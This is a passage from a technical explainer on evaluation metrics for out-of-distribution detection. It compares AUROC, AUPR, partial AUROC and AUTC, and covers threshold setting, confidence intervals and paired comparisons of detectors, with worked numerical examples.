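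The same paper also compares MSP with a "confidence branch", an extra output that learns to estimate how confident the classifier should be. On CIFAR-10, the branch had a higher AUROC than MSP (86.9% against 84.4%) and a lower FPR95 (38.7% against 49.3%), but also a lower AUPR (48.6% against 51.9%). Hendrycks and colleagues describe the branch as an improvement over MSP, which is true on two of the three metrics. The figures are averages over several kinds of anomaly, so by Davis and Goadrich's theorem, the branch's ROC curve must have been below MSP's at some point for at least one kind.

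### An example with ten images

A small example shows why neither ranking is simply correct. Suppose a test has eight ID images and two anomalies. Detector A ranks the anomalies 1st and 10th, and detector B ranks them 5th and 6th.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 50% | 50% |
| Average precision | 60% | 27% |
| False positive rate when it catches both anomalies | 100% | 50% |

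For detector A, the first anomaly outranks all eight ID images and the second outranks none. For detector B, each anomaly outranks four ID images. Both detectors therefore order 8 of the 16 pairs of anomaly and ID image correctly. Average precision is (1/1 + 2/10)/2 = 0.60 for A and (1/5 + 2/6)/2 ≈ 0.27 for B.

A user who has time to check only one image should choose A, because its top-ranked image is an anomaly. A user who must find every anomaly should choose B, because all of them are among its first six images. With A, that user would have to check all ten.

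On AUROC alone, both detectors are at chance. Average precision puts them on opposite sides of it: over all possible rankings of these ten images, the mean is 37%. (This is higher than the base rate of 20% because the test is so small.)

### What the two metrics reward

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common claim that AUPR is the better metric for comparing models whenever positives are rare. Their first theorem writes both metrics in the same form. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen anomaly, used as the threshold, and let $\pi$ be the base rate. Then

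$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPR} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(S>t)}\right]$$

The denominator $P(S>t)$ is the firing rate, the share of all images that the detector flags at that threshold. Both formulas use the same thresholds and false positive rates, but AUPR divides each false positive rate by the firing rate. False positives therefore count for more at strict thresholds, where the detector flags few images.

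The ten-image example can be worked through this way, counting the anomaly at the threshold as flagged. For detector A, the false positive rates at the two anomalies are 0% and 100%, and the firing rates are 10% and 100%. For detector B, the false positive rates are both 50%, and the firing rates are 50% and 60%. The false positive rates average 50% for both detectors, which gives the same AUROC. With the division, however,

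$$\text{AUPR}_A = 1 - 0.8 \cdot \frac{0 + 1}{2} = 0.60$$

$$\text{AUPR}_B = 1 - 0.8 \cdot \frac{0.5/0.5 + 0.5/0.6}{2} \approx 0.27$$

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the metrics should depend on how people will use the model, not on class imbalance. That is a little too strong, because the firing rate depends on the base rate, and AUPR concentrates more on the top of the ranking as anomalies become rarer. Consider a strict threshold with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1%, and a loose one with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20%. In a balanced test, the firing rates are 25.5% and 57.5%, so AUPR gives the same false positive rate about 2.3 times as much weight at the strict threshold. With one anomaly per 1,000 ID images, the firing rates are about 1% and 20%, and the ratio of the weights is about 19.

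Their second theorem concerns the smallest possible improvement to a ranking. They define a mistake as a positive ranked directly below a negative, and correct it by swapping the two. Each swap puts exactly one positive-negative pair in the right order, so it always raises AUROC by the same amount. AUPR generally rises more when the swap is nearer the top of the ranking.

Suppose a detector ranks the two anomalies in the ten-image test 2nd and 10th. Its AUROC is 44% and its average precision is 35%. Moving the first anomaly up one place raises AUROC to 50% and average precision to 60%. Moving the second anomaly up one place instead also raises AUROC to 50%, but raises average precision only to 36%. Yet only the second change helps a user who must catch both anomalies, because they can then check nine images instead of ten.

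According to the theorem, a correction nearer the top of the ranking always raises AUPR more than one lower down, but this can fail when several anomalies are close together lower down. If anomalies are ranked 5th, 6th and 8th, moving the first up one place raises the precision at that anomaly from 1/5 to 1/4, a gain of 0.050. Moving the last up one place raises it from 3/8 to 3/7, a gain of 0.054. Higher corrections still raise AUPR more in most rankings, because precision usually decreases down the list.

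From these results McDermott and colleagues derive advice about which metric to use:

- With no particular application in mind, use AUROC, because there is no reason to value one correction over another.
- When missing a positive is very costly, as in cancer screening, use AUROC, because the corrections that matter are low in the ranking.
- When false positives are very costly and fairness between groups is not a concern, use AUPR. Their example is choosing a few candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

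The cancer screening argument shows only that AUROC is better than AUPR for screening. AUROC gives low-scoring positives no extra weight, so a metric measured at high recall, such as the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of anomalies, would suit screening better than either.

The advice on general comparisons is open to the objection that weighting all corrections equally treats a false positive rate of 60% as being as relevant as one of 1%. The higher rate is usually less relevant when anomalies are rare, because most users would need a strict threshold to keep false alarms manageable and would care mainly about the top of the ranking. The exceptions are applications where a missed anomaly is so serious that people are willing to check a large share of all inputs. Rarity is therefore evidence about the thresholds people will use, although it does not logically require a metric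 like AUPR.

### Subgroups, and easy and hard anomalies

The third theorem is about data with two subgroups, such as two patient populations, that have different rates of positives. It assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated for one group, so that, for example, exactly 10% of that group's cases with a score of 10% are positive. As the rate of positives in that group approaches zero, the probability that the correction that would raise AUPR most lies entirely within the other group approaches one. Choosing models by AUPR could therefore improve results mainly for the group where positives are more common.

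McDermott and colleagues tested this on artificial data with positive rates of 5% and 1% in the two groups and an overall AUROC of about 85%. In one experiment, they repeatedly made whichever single correction raised the chosen metric most. In another, they generated 15 random rearrangements of the ranking at each step, moving each score by at most three places, and kept the best. The AUROC of both groups rose together when they selected by AUROC, but when they selected by AUPR, the group with more positives improved much faster, and in the second experiment the other group's AUROC fell.

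These datasets were small. The second experiment used 100 cases per group, so the group with a 1% rate had about one positive. The researchers repeated the procedure on 20 random datasets, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, but the simulation still shows it only under favourable conditions.

The results on real data were weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four common fairness datasets, covering income, criminal reoffending, law school and hospital records, and compared groups by sex and by race. They tested whether models with a high overall AUPR tended to favour the group with more positives more than models with a high overall AUROC did. The results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives, but the effect appeared where the rates differed more. Its size correlated strongly with the difference in rates (a rank correlation of 0.905 across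 the dataset and attribute combinations). None of the real datasets came close to the fivefold difference in the simulation.

The theorem assumes that each subgroup contains both positives and negatives, so it does not apply directly to an OOD test set that mixes easy and hard anomalies. In such a test set, each type of anomaly contains only positives, and all types share the same ID images. It still seems reasonable to infer from the first two theorems that AUPR would usually give more credit for progress on easy anomalies, because they tend to be near the top of the ranking and hard ones lower down.

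An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A test set has 1,000 ID images, ten easy anomalies and ten hard ones. Each easy anomaly ranks below ten ID images, and each hard anomaly ranks below 300. A researcher can choose between two improved detectors. One moves the easy anomalies above every ID image, and the other moves the hard anomalies up so that each ranks below only 200 ID images.

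| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 84.5% | 19% |
| Better on easy anomalies | 85.0% | 52% |
| Better on hard anomalies | 89.5% | 20% |

The first improvement raises AUPR much more than the second does, while the second raises AUROC more. A reviewer who could check only ten images would prefer the first improved detector, since it would show them ten anomalies and the second would show none. But a researcher trying to make progress on near-OOD detection would learn almost nothing from AUPR. Reporting results separately for each type of anomaly avoids relying on one average to choose between the detectors.

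### When reviewers can check only the top few alarms

Suppose a team can check 50 images a day. They care how many of those 50 are anomalies, and the order of the remaining thousands is irrelevant. The case for AUPR is strongest here, and McDermott and colleagues accept it where false positives are costly and fairness is not a concern. But AUPR still averages over every anomaly, including those the team will never see, so other metrics fit this situation more closely.

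Precision at $k$ is the share of anomalies among the $k$ images with the highest scores. For the team above, $k$ would be 50 and each test batch would contain a typical day's images. The result depends heavily on $k$. In the ten-image example, precision at 1 is 100% for detector A and 0% for detector B. Both score 20% at 5, but B scores higher at 6, with 33% against 17%. The metric also depends on the base rate and batch size, so a value from a benchmark with thousands of anomalies would not carry over to a day with two.

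*VAE-Inf* (2026), a method for classifying data with rare positives, uses a closely related rule to choose a threshold. Because many of the methods it compares do not come with a threshold, it flags a share of cases equal to the share of positives, for example the top 0.17% of credit card transactions. The number of flagged cases then equals the number of positives, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. In practice, users would have to estimate the share of positives beforehand.

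Partial AUROC takes another approach and measures the area only up to a chosen false positive rate. Richardson and colleagues use a limit of 10% and rescale the area with a correction known by the name of McClish, which keeps the chance level at 50%. If $A$ is the area up to a limit $m$, the corrected value is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{A - m^2/2}{m - m^2/2}\right)$$

Here $m^2/2$ is the area for random scores and $m$ is the area for a perfect detector. Saito and Rehmsmeier's two score distributions have the same full AUROC of 80%, but the formula gives 71% for the classifier with good early retrieval and 57% for the other. Richardson and colleagues present partial AUROC as their answer to Saito and Rehmsmeier. It distinguishes between such classifiers, as AUPR does, but its value stays the same when the base rate changes.

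The limit on the false positive rate still has to suit the application. At one anomaly per 1,000 ID images, a false positive rate of 10% means 100 false alarms per anomaly, so a limit of 10% would include many thresholds that are far too loose. A limit of 0.1% would be more realistic, but in a test with 9,000 ID images, the result would depend on only nine of them.

Privacy research has adopted very strict limits on false positives. *PSA*, a forum post on metrics for classifiers in AI alignment research, describes a paper on attacks that reveal private information. The paper recommended reporting the true positive rate at false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.001%. An attack that does slightly better than chance on everyone can have the same AUROC as one that poses a real threat to a few people. The post recommends similar standards for alignment research. A false positive rate of 0.001% is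 one error in 100,000 negatives, and most image benchmarks contain fewer negatives than that.

### Responses and metric choices in 2025 and 2026

The claim that AUPR should be used when positives are rare often has weak support. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, with help from a language model, and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most common citation was a paper by Davis and Goadrich, who recommended precision-recall curves for imbalanced data but never argued that the area under them is a better way to choose between models. Richardson and colleagues also trace the belief to that paper and describe the relevant remark as an aside made without empirical evidence.

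Part of the disagreement comes from two separate complaints about AUROC. The first is that its values look too high. When anomalies are rare, a detector can have an AUROC of 95% but very low precision, so a reader who takes AUROC as a measure of how trustworthy the alarms are will be misled. McDermott and colleagues reply that this has no bearing on which of two models is better. The second complaint is that AUROC can rank detectors in the wrong order for a user who needs few false alarms. The crossing curves of Davis and Goadrich are good evidence for this second complaint, which is the only one of the two that gives a reason to choose a different metric for ranking detectors.

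Recent papers still repeat the first complaint. *What Information Matters?* (2026), on OOD detection in graph data, warns that AUROC can be overly optimistic when anomalies are rare and that AUPR is better suited to that case, though it reports both along with FPR95. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, gives the same warning. *VAE-Inf* favors AUPR, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier. OOD detection benchmarks still usually use AUROC, with AUPR as a supplement. Gutbrod and colleagues make AUROC the primary metric for their medical images. *OOD-RL-Bench* also uses AUROC as its primary metric, but recommends also reporting AUPR where performance on the positive class matters most.

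The choice between AUROC and AUPR matters when researchers use the metric to select a model. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) selects the classifier with the highest AUPR on validation data because many abnormalities are rare. This is a sensible criterion for drawing attention to the most suspicious scans. McDermott and colleagues would advise using AUROC if the purpose is to make sure that no abnormality is missed, however rare the abnormalities are.

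Chicco and Jurman's alternative, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), measures the correlation between a detector's decisions and the true labels. It uses all four counts in the confusion matrix, but it requires a threshold. Richardson and colleagues found that its value at a fixed threshold changes with the base rate.

Hermary and colleagues compared AUROC, AUPR, F1 and MCC but did not choose a best metric. They argue that all four are useful if readers take the share of anomalies into account. That share, which equals chance AUPR, varies widely between benchmarks. In the UCR archive of time series, 0.19% of time points are anomalous. When researchers treat one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, the share is 90%. In MVTec AD, a set of industrial inspection photographs, 73% of the test images show a defect but only 3.3% of the pixels belong to one. Chance AUPR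 on these photographs therefore depends on whether the task is to flag defective images or to locate the defects.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) deals with this by reporting average precision separately for each share of anomalies, alongside AUROC.

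## Thresholds and error margins when few anomalies are available

AUROC and AUPR depend only on how a detector ranks images. Users also have to pick a threshold, usually before seeing the anomalies the detector will have to detect. They need to know, too, how far a benchmark result could be off because of the particular images in the test.

### Nine simulated detectors

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) argue in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that the usual metrics hide how hard it is to choose a threshold. They simulated the scores of nine imaginary detectors in three groups of three. The detectors in each group have the same AUROC to four decimal places (100% in the first group, a little over 95% in the second and almost 85% in the third), but they spread their scores differently between 0 and 1.

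All three detectors in the first group separate ID images from anomalies perfectly, so the usual metrics give them all a perfect result. But one detector leaves a wide gap between the two sets of scores, so many thresholds would work, while another leaves such a narrow gap that a small change of threshold would cause many errors.

One detector in the second group gives ID images and anomalies very similar scores. If the threshold is slightly too low, it flags many ID images, and if it is slightly too high, it misses a large share of the anomalies. Only one standard metric penalises this detector: the share of anomalies missed when it accepts 95% of ID images. But in the third group, the same metric is best for a detector that spreads its ID scores evenly over the whole range, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues consider undesirable.

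### AUTC and its limits

Their proposed metric is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It uses two curves, which plot the false positive rate and the miss rate (or false negative rate) against the threshold as it moves from 0 to 1. AUTC is the average of the areas under them:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{\text{AUFPR} + \text{AUFNR}}{2}$$

Lower is better. AUTC is 0 if every ID image scores 0 and every anomaly scores 1, about 0.5 for random scores, and 1 if the scores are exactly the wrong way round. It does not depend on the base rate or on which class is positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list several limits:

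- AUTC favours scores close to 0 and 1, which is undesirable if the score should be a realistic probability that an image is OOD.
- It gives false alarms and misses equal weight, although their costs may differ. They recommend reporting the two areas separately or weighting them.
- It changes when someone transforms the scores.
- Like AUROC, it covers all thresholds, so it needs a result at a fixed threshold alongside it.

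The third limit is more serious than its place in a list suggests. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the false positive curve equals the mean score of the ID images, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the mean score of the anomalies. Therefore

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\text{mean anomaly score} - \text{mean ID score})}{2}$$

AUTC depends only on the distance between the average ID score and the average anomaly score. A detector that gives every ID image 0.45 and every anomaly 0.55 makes no errors at a threshold of 0.5, yet its AUTC is 0.45, close to the value for random scores. With another detector, 90% of ID images score 0 and the rest score 1, while 90% of anomalies score 1 and the rest score 0. It gets 10% of each class wrong at every threshold between 0 and 1, but its AUTC is better, at 0.10. In the simulations, too, a detector from the 95% group has one of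 the two best AUTCs, ahead of two detectors that separate the classes perfectly.

Stretching the first detector's scores, so that 0.45 becomes 0.05 and 0.55 becomes 0.95, would lower its AUTC to 0.05 without changing the order of any two images. A user who sets the threshold at a percentile of the ID scores would flag the same images before and after. A wide gap therefore helps only users who choose thresholds on the score's own scale. Energies and feature distances do not naturally range from 0 to 1, so their AUTC also depends on how the researcher rescales them to that range.

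AUTC has since had some use. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding, discusses it alongside AUROC and FPR95 as a measure of how well the scores separate.

### One threshold for every kind of anomaly

The 2023 paper's second argument, which does not depend on AUTC, is that benchmarks usually treat each OOD dataset as a separate problem. Metrics that need a threshold may use a different one for each dataset, but a deployed detector has one threshold for all inputs.

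Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested this on two detectors for CIFAR-10 classifiers, ODIN and SNGP. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters each image. SNGP changes the network so that its internal representation preserves distances between images, and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The anomalies came from Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of 200 kinds of object), LSUN (scenes) and SVHN (house numbers). For each detector, they set one threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows the results in percent.

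| Anomalies | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: anomalies missed | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1 | 4.3 | 97.4 | 14.1 |
| LSUN | 97.9 | 11.4 | 99.1 | 5.0 |
| SVHN | 89.9 | 50.9 | 99.1 | 5.0 |

ODIN's AUROC on SVHN would count as good or nearly excellent on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, but the detector misses half of the house-number images.

The paper also reports error rates with a separate threshold for each OOD dataset, set where the false positive rate equals the miss rate. ODIN's error rate is then 4.7% on Tiny ImageNet and 18.5% on SVHN, but no single setting of ODIN achieves both. The SVHN threshold wrongly flags 18.5% of CIFAR-10 images, whatever anomalies they are mixed with. The Tiny ImageNet threshold wrongly flags only 4.7%, but it would miss just over half of the SVHN images. To choose between the thresholds, a user would need to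 know which kind of anomaly to expect, and the detector should supply that information.

A threshold can also be set using a separate set of validation anomalies. With CIFAR-100 images as the validation anomalies and the threshold again set at the point of equal error rates, ODIN missed 17.0% of SVHN anomalies and SNGP missed 0.8%. Their false positive rates were 19.6% and 16.2%. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 more than the other datasets do, so catching most of its images requires a low threshold, which produces more false positives.

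This experiment was meant to demonstrate the procedure, and one trained model of each kind is not enough to show which method is better. The results are still a useful check on AUTC. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC (0.264 against 0.336), although ODIN has the higher AUROC and misses less than a third as many anomalies at the same false positive rate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that changing the threshold affected the miss rate most on the datasets with the worst AUTC, which were SVHN for ODIN and Tiny ImageNet for SNGP. Each detector also has its lowest AUROC on that same dataset, so AUROC would also have identified these cases.

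Only the false-alarm version of FPR95 has the problem of changing thresholds, because its threshold depends on the anomalies in the test. *OOD-RL-Bench* uses this version and averages the results over nine kinds of anomaly, so the average describes a detector with its threshold adjusted for each kind.

### A threshold from 20 anomalies or from ID images

A threshold set from a few anomalies is also very imprecise, because it depends on a single image's score. To catch 95% of 20 anomalies, the threshold has to be the second-lowest score among them.

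A threshold set at the second-lowest score among 20 anomalies catches 95% of those 20, but it may catch anywhere from 75% to 99% of all such anomalies. This range comes from the theory of order statistics. If the 20 anomalies are a random sample, the share of all such anomalies that score below the threshold follows a Beta(2, 19) distribution, and in 95% of samples this share is between 1.2% and 24.9%. With 2,000 anomalies, a threshold meant to catch 95% would catch about 94% to 96%.

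The resulting FPR95 varies even more. If a detector's scores for ID images and anomalies follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 90%, its true FPR95, as a false alarm rate, is 43%. Tests with 20 anomalies would give values from about 13% to 67%, even with an unlimited number of ID images.

A threshold based on ID images needs no anomalies. *DSDE* (2024), a paper on choosing among pretrained models for OOD detection, describes this as a statistical test with one sample. The null hypothesis is that a new image comes from the same distribution as the ID images. The p-value is the share of ID images with a score at least as unusual as the new image's, and the detector flags the new image if this share is below a chosen level such as 5%. The paper's formula uses the training images for the comparison, but images kept out of training are safer because a network is often more confident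 on its training images.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, explain how accurate such a threshold is. Given $n$ held-out ID images and a target false positive rate $\tau$, the true false positive rate follows the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\tau \rfloor$$

For a target of 5%, this gives the following ranges:

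| Held-out ID images | True false positive rate in 95% of samples |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Novello and colleagues checked the formula on about 530,000 spare SVHN images, with house numbers as the known class. They divided the images into 53 sets of 10,000, used each set to target a 10% false positive rate, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The 53 results closely followed the predicted distribution.

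ID images are usually plentiful, so this kind of threshold can be accurate even when anomalies are scarce. Measuring its miss rate still requires anomalies. With only 20 test anomalies, a detector with a true miss rate of 14% would catch them all about 5% of the time, so a perfect result doesn't show that a detector's true miss rate is close to zero.

### The standard error of AUROC

The standard error of a metric is the typical size of its random variation from one test sample to another. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for AUROC, which they took from earlier statistical work and applied to radiology. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n_A$ anomalies and $n_N$ ID images, it is

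$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_A-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_N-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_A\, n_N}}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random anomalies both score higher than one random ID image, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random anomaly scores higher than two random ID images. Both can be calculated from the scores. For planning a test in advance, Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

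With $A = 0.90$, $Q_1$ is 0.818 and $Q_2$ is 0.853. For 50 anomalies and 10,000 ID images, the formula becomes

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 49 \cdot 0.0082 + 9{,}999 \cdot 0.0426}{500{,}000}} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 percentage points. The table gives the result for other test sizes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side.

| Anomalies | ID images | Standard error | 95% interval for an AUROC of 90% |
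|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.032 | 83.7% to 96.3% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.029 | 84.2% to 95.8% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.029 | 84.3% to 95.7% |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.029 | 84.3% to 95.7% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0.015 | 87.1% to 92.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 89.1% to 90.9% |

Increasing the number of anomalies from 50 to 2,000 lowers the standard error by more than four fifths, while increasing the number of in-distribution images from 50 to 100,000 lowers it by less than a tenth.

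This is because each anomaly scores higher than some share of the ID images, and AUROC is the mean of these shares. A large ID set makes the estimate of each share precise but does not reduce how much the shares vary between anomalies. Under the approximation above, the shares have a standard deviation of about 0.21, so the mean of 50 of them has a standard error of $0.21/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.029.

Hanley and McNeil found that the approximation hardly depended on whether the scores followed normal, gamma or exponential distributions. But the approximation may underestimate the standard error in OOD detection, where a test set can mix obvious anomalies with ones the detector cannot recognise. In the worst case, 90% of anomalies score higher than every ID image and 10% score lower than every one. AUROC is still 90%, but with 50 anomalies the standard error is 0.042. Calculating $Q_1$ and $Q_2$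 from the actual scores avoids this problem.

The symmetric interval can also extend above 100% when AUROC is close to 100% and anomalies are few. For an AUROC of 98% with 20 anomalies, it runs from about 94% to 102%. Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric interval in such cases, because estimates near the upper limit have more room to vary downwards than upwards.

*Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025), a later simulation study, also found that the number of anomalies matters rather than their rarity. The bias of AUROC, its variability, and how often its confidence intervals contained the true value all depended on the size of the smaller class, not on the event rate. The study concludes that AUROC is reliable for rare events if the total number of events is moderately large.

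Novello and colleagues propose a more cautious AUROC, which replaces each false positive rate on the ROC curve with an upper bound. The bounds hold at all thresholds at once with a chosen probability, such as 99%. On the CIFAR and ImageNet-200 benchmarks of OpenOOD, this lowered AUROC by roughly one or two points. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, MSP fell from 87.7% to 86.6% and a nearest-neighbour detector fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. They point out that new methods often lead by only a fraction of a point. Their correction accounts for sampling error in the ID images but not in the anomalies, which are used to estimate the true positive rates. With 9,000 ID images and 50 anomalies, it would leave out most of the uncertainty.

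### AUPR and precision with few anomalies

One image can change AUPR a lot when anomalies are few. If 20 anomalies fill the top 20 places in a ranking, average precision is 100%. Putting a single ID image above them lowers it to 87%, because precision drops to 1/2 at the first anomaly, 2/3 at the second, and so on. With 2,000 anomalies, the same image would lower it only to 99.6%. In a test with 10,000 ID images, AUROC would fall by 0.01 percentage points in both cases.

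Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, used simulations to find reliable ways to estimate AUPR and its error. They drew scores from three pairs of distributions for which they knew the true AUPR, made 10% of the examples positive in the main experiments, and repeated each test 10,000 times. With only ten positives, most of the eight estimators they tried overestimated AUPR on average. Average precision was one of the three they recommended, because it approached the true value as the samples grew and did not assume a particular score distribution.

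They then tested four kinds of 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true value in at least 95% of tests. Two of them did so consistently. The simpler one treats AUPR as if it were a proportion measured on the positives alone. For an AUPR of $\theta$ with $n$ positives, the interval is

$$\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

The other method calculates the interval on the log-odds, $\log(\theta/(1-\theta))$, and converts the result back, which keeps the limits between 0 and 1. For an AUPR of 60% with 20 anomalies, the first method gives 39% to 81% and the second gives 38% to 79%. With 2,000 anomalies, both give about 58% to 62%.

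The bootstrap did worse. It repeatedly resamples the test set with replacement, keeping its size the same, and uses the spread of the results as the interval. With small samples, its intervals contained the true AUPR less than 95% of the time. Ten-fold cross-validation did even worse, with coverage below 75% in some cases. Boyd and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to bias, since both methods calculate AUPR on data with fewer distinct positives than the full test set. They stress that a dataset of 200 examples may look adequate but has only 20 positives if the base rate is 10%.

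Precision-recall curves are also hard to read in small tests. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) describes them as very jagged when there are 10 to 100 positives. It fits a statistical model to the scores, which gives a smooth curve with confidence bounds. But the model may not match the data. In simulations by Boyd and colleagues, an estimator that assumed normally distributed scores worked very well when the scores were normal and approached the wrong value when they were not.

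A large ID set can, however, help a great deal in estimating precision at a fixed threshold. Brabec and colleagues show how to calculate the error in precision from the errors in the true and false positive rates. If each rate has a 95% interval and the two samples are independent, both intervals contain the true values about 90% of the time. The lowest and highest values that these intervals allow for precision then form a 90% interval.

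A detector that catches 12 of 20 anomalies and flags 10 of 10,000 ID images has an estimated precision of 37.5% when there is one anomaly per 1,000 ID images. But the true positive rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.18%, so precision could be anywhere from 16% to 63%. If the detector had caught 1,200 of 2,000 anomalies, the range would still be 24% to 56%, because the estimate of the false positive rate is based on only ten false alarms. At strict thresholds, a researcher needs more ID images as well as more anomalies.

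### Comparing two detectors on the same images

Confirming a small difference between detectors takes a large test set. According to Hanley and McNeil, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 960 positives and 960 negatives per detector to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an AUROC of 90% from one of 92.5%. Their formula gives about 6,200 of each for distinguishing 90% from 91%.

These figures assume that the two detectors are tested on different images. In OOD benchmarks, researchers normally run all detectors on the same ones, which makes the comparison more precise. An unusually difficult set of anomalies lowers both AUROCs, and much of this shared variation disappears from the difference:

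$$\text{Var}(A_1 - A_2) = \text{Var}(A_1) + \text{Var}(A_2) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A_1, A_2)$$

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, introduced a way to estimate the covariance without assuming a particular distribution of scores. For each detector, their method calculates the share of ID images that each anomaly outranks and the share of anomalies that outrank each ID image. The variances and covariances of these shares give the standard error of the difference in AUROC.

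For example, two detectors might have AUROCs of 90% and 93% on the same 50 anomalies, each with a standard error of about 2.9 points. If the results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 4.1 points, and the 3-point gap would not be significant. If the correlation between the two AUROCs is 0.9, the standard error of the difference is only 1.3 points, and the gap is significant at the 5% level. *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a page in the manual for the statistics software MedCalc, warns that treating paired AUROCs as independent can hide a real improvement.

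Overlapping confidence intervals are therefore not evidence that two detectors tested on the same images perform equally well. The relevant interval is the one for the difference in their performance.

DeLong's method applies only to AUROC. For AUPR or FPR95, a researcher can use a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw anomalies and ID images separately, with replacement, keeping the original number of each.
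2. Calculate the metric for both detectors on this same sample, and record the difference.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Resampling the two classes separately keeps the base rate constant, which Boyd and colleagues recommend for AUPR. Toolboxes such as *meval* (2025) provide bootstrap intervals for AUROC and for areas based on precision and recall. But resampling cannot add kinds of anomaly that the test lacks, and Boyd and colleagues found poor coverage with 20 positives, so small tests call for caution. Neither DeLong's method nor the bootstrap accounts for differences between training runs, because both treat the trained classifiers as fixed.

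### Images from one class are not independent

All of these formulas treat each anomaly as a separate piece of evidence, but OOD test sets contain many images of each class. The Describable Textures Dataset, for instance, has 5,640 images, 120 for each of 47 kinds of texture, such as striped or woven. If a detector recognises one striped surface as unfamiliar, it will probably recognise many of the others, so a second striped image adds less evidence than the first.

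The standard formula for clustered samples shows how large the effect can be. With $m$ images per class, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the part of the variation between anomalies that comes from differences between classes. The next table assumes a $\rho$ of 0.2, an invented but moderate value, with an AUROC of 90% and 10,000 ID images.

| Anomaly classes | Images per class | Total anomalies | Standard error |
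|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.021 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.008 |

With 20 classes, 2,000 images give only about as much precision as 96 independent ones. Collecting ten times as many images of the same classes would barely reduce the standard error, while collecting 2,000 images from 200 classes instead would reduce it by more than half.

A bootstrap can take this into account by drawing whole classes of anomalies instead of single images. Each time it draws the striped textures, for example, it adds all 120 images to the sample. The classifier's list of ID classes is fixed, so ID images can be drawn individually within each class. The resulting interval describes how the detector might do on other anomaly classes of a similar kind, while an interval from drawing single images describes only new images of the same classes. The latter is enough for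 a factory looking for one known contaminant, but most users of OOD detection do not know which classes will turn up.

*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) also keeps anomaly classes together, but for a different reason. It divides the ID images into folds that each contain every known class, and assigns each whole OOD class to a single fold. This keeps the OOD classes in the test fold unknown to a detector that trained on outliers from the other folds. In the best case, the procedure almost completely reproduced the significant differences between detectors found in a larger set of experiments, with an agreement of 9.86 out of 10. This supports using it to compare detectors, but does not show that the variation between folds gives a correct standard error.

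Their work also raises the question of what counts as a separate class. In one example, a husky is much harder than a bird to recognise as unfamiliar for a classifier trained on cocker spaniels and Labradors. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues therefore spread the broader categories across all folds, so that each test contains both close and distant relatives of the known classes. Related classes also cause a problem for a bootstrap. If a test set has 30 dog breeds and 30 bird species, results within each group will probably be similar, so drawing the 60 classes separately could still make the interval too narrow. Drawing the two groups as wholes would account for the similarity, but two groups are far too few to estimate variation.

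The same difficulty arises with whole datasets. At the same threshold, ODIN missed 4.3% of the anomalies from Tiny ImageNet and 50.9% of those from SVHN. Testing thousands more images from one dataset would make the estimate for that dataset more precise but would not help estimate the miss rate on the other.

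## Test sets selected to fool a classifier

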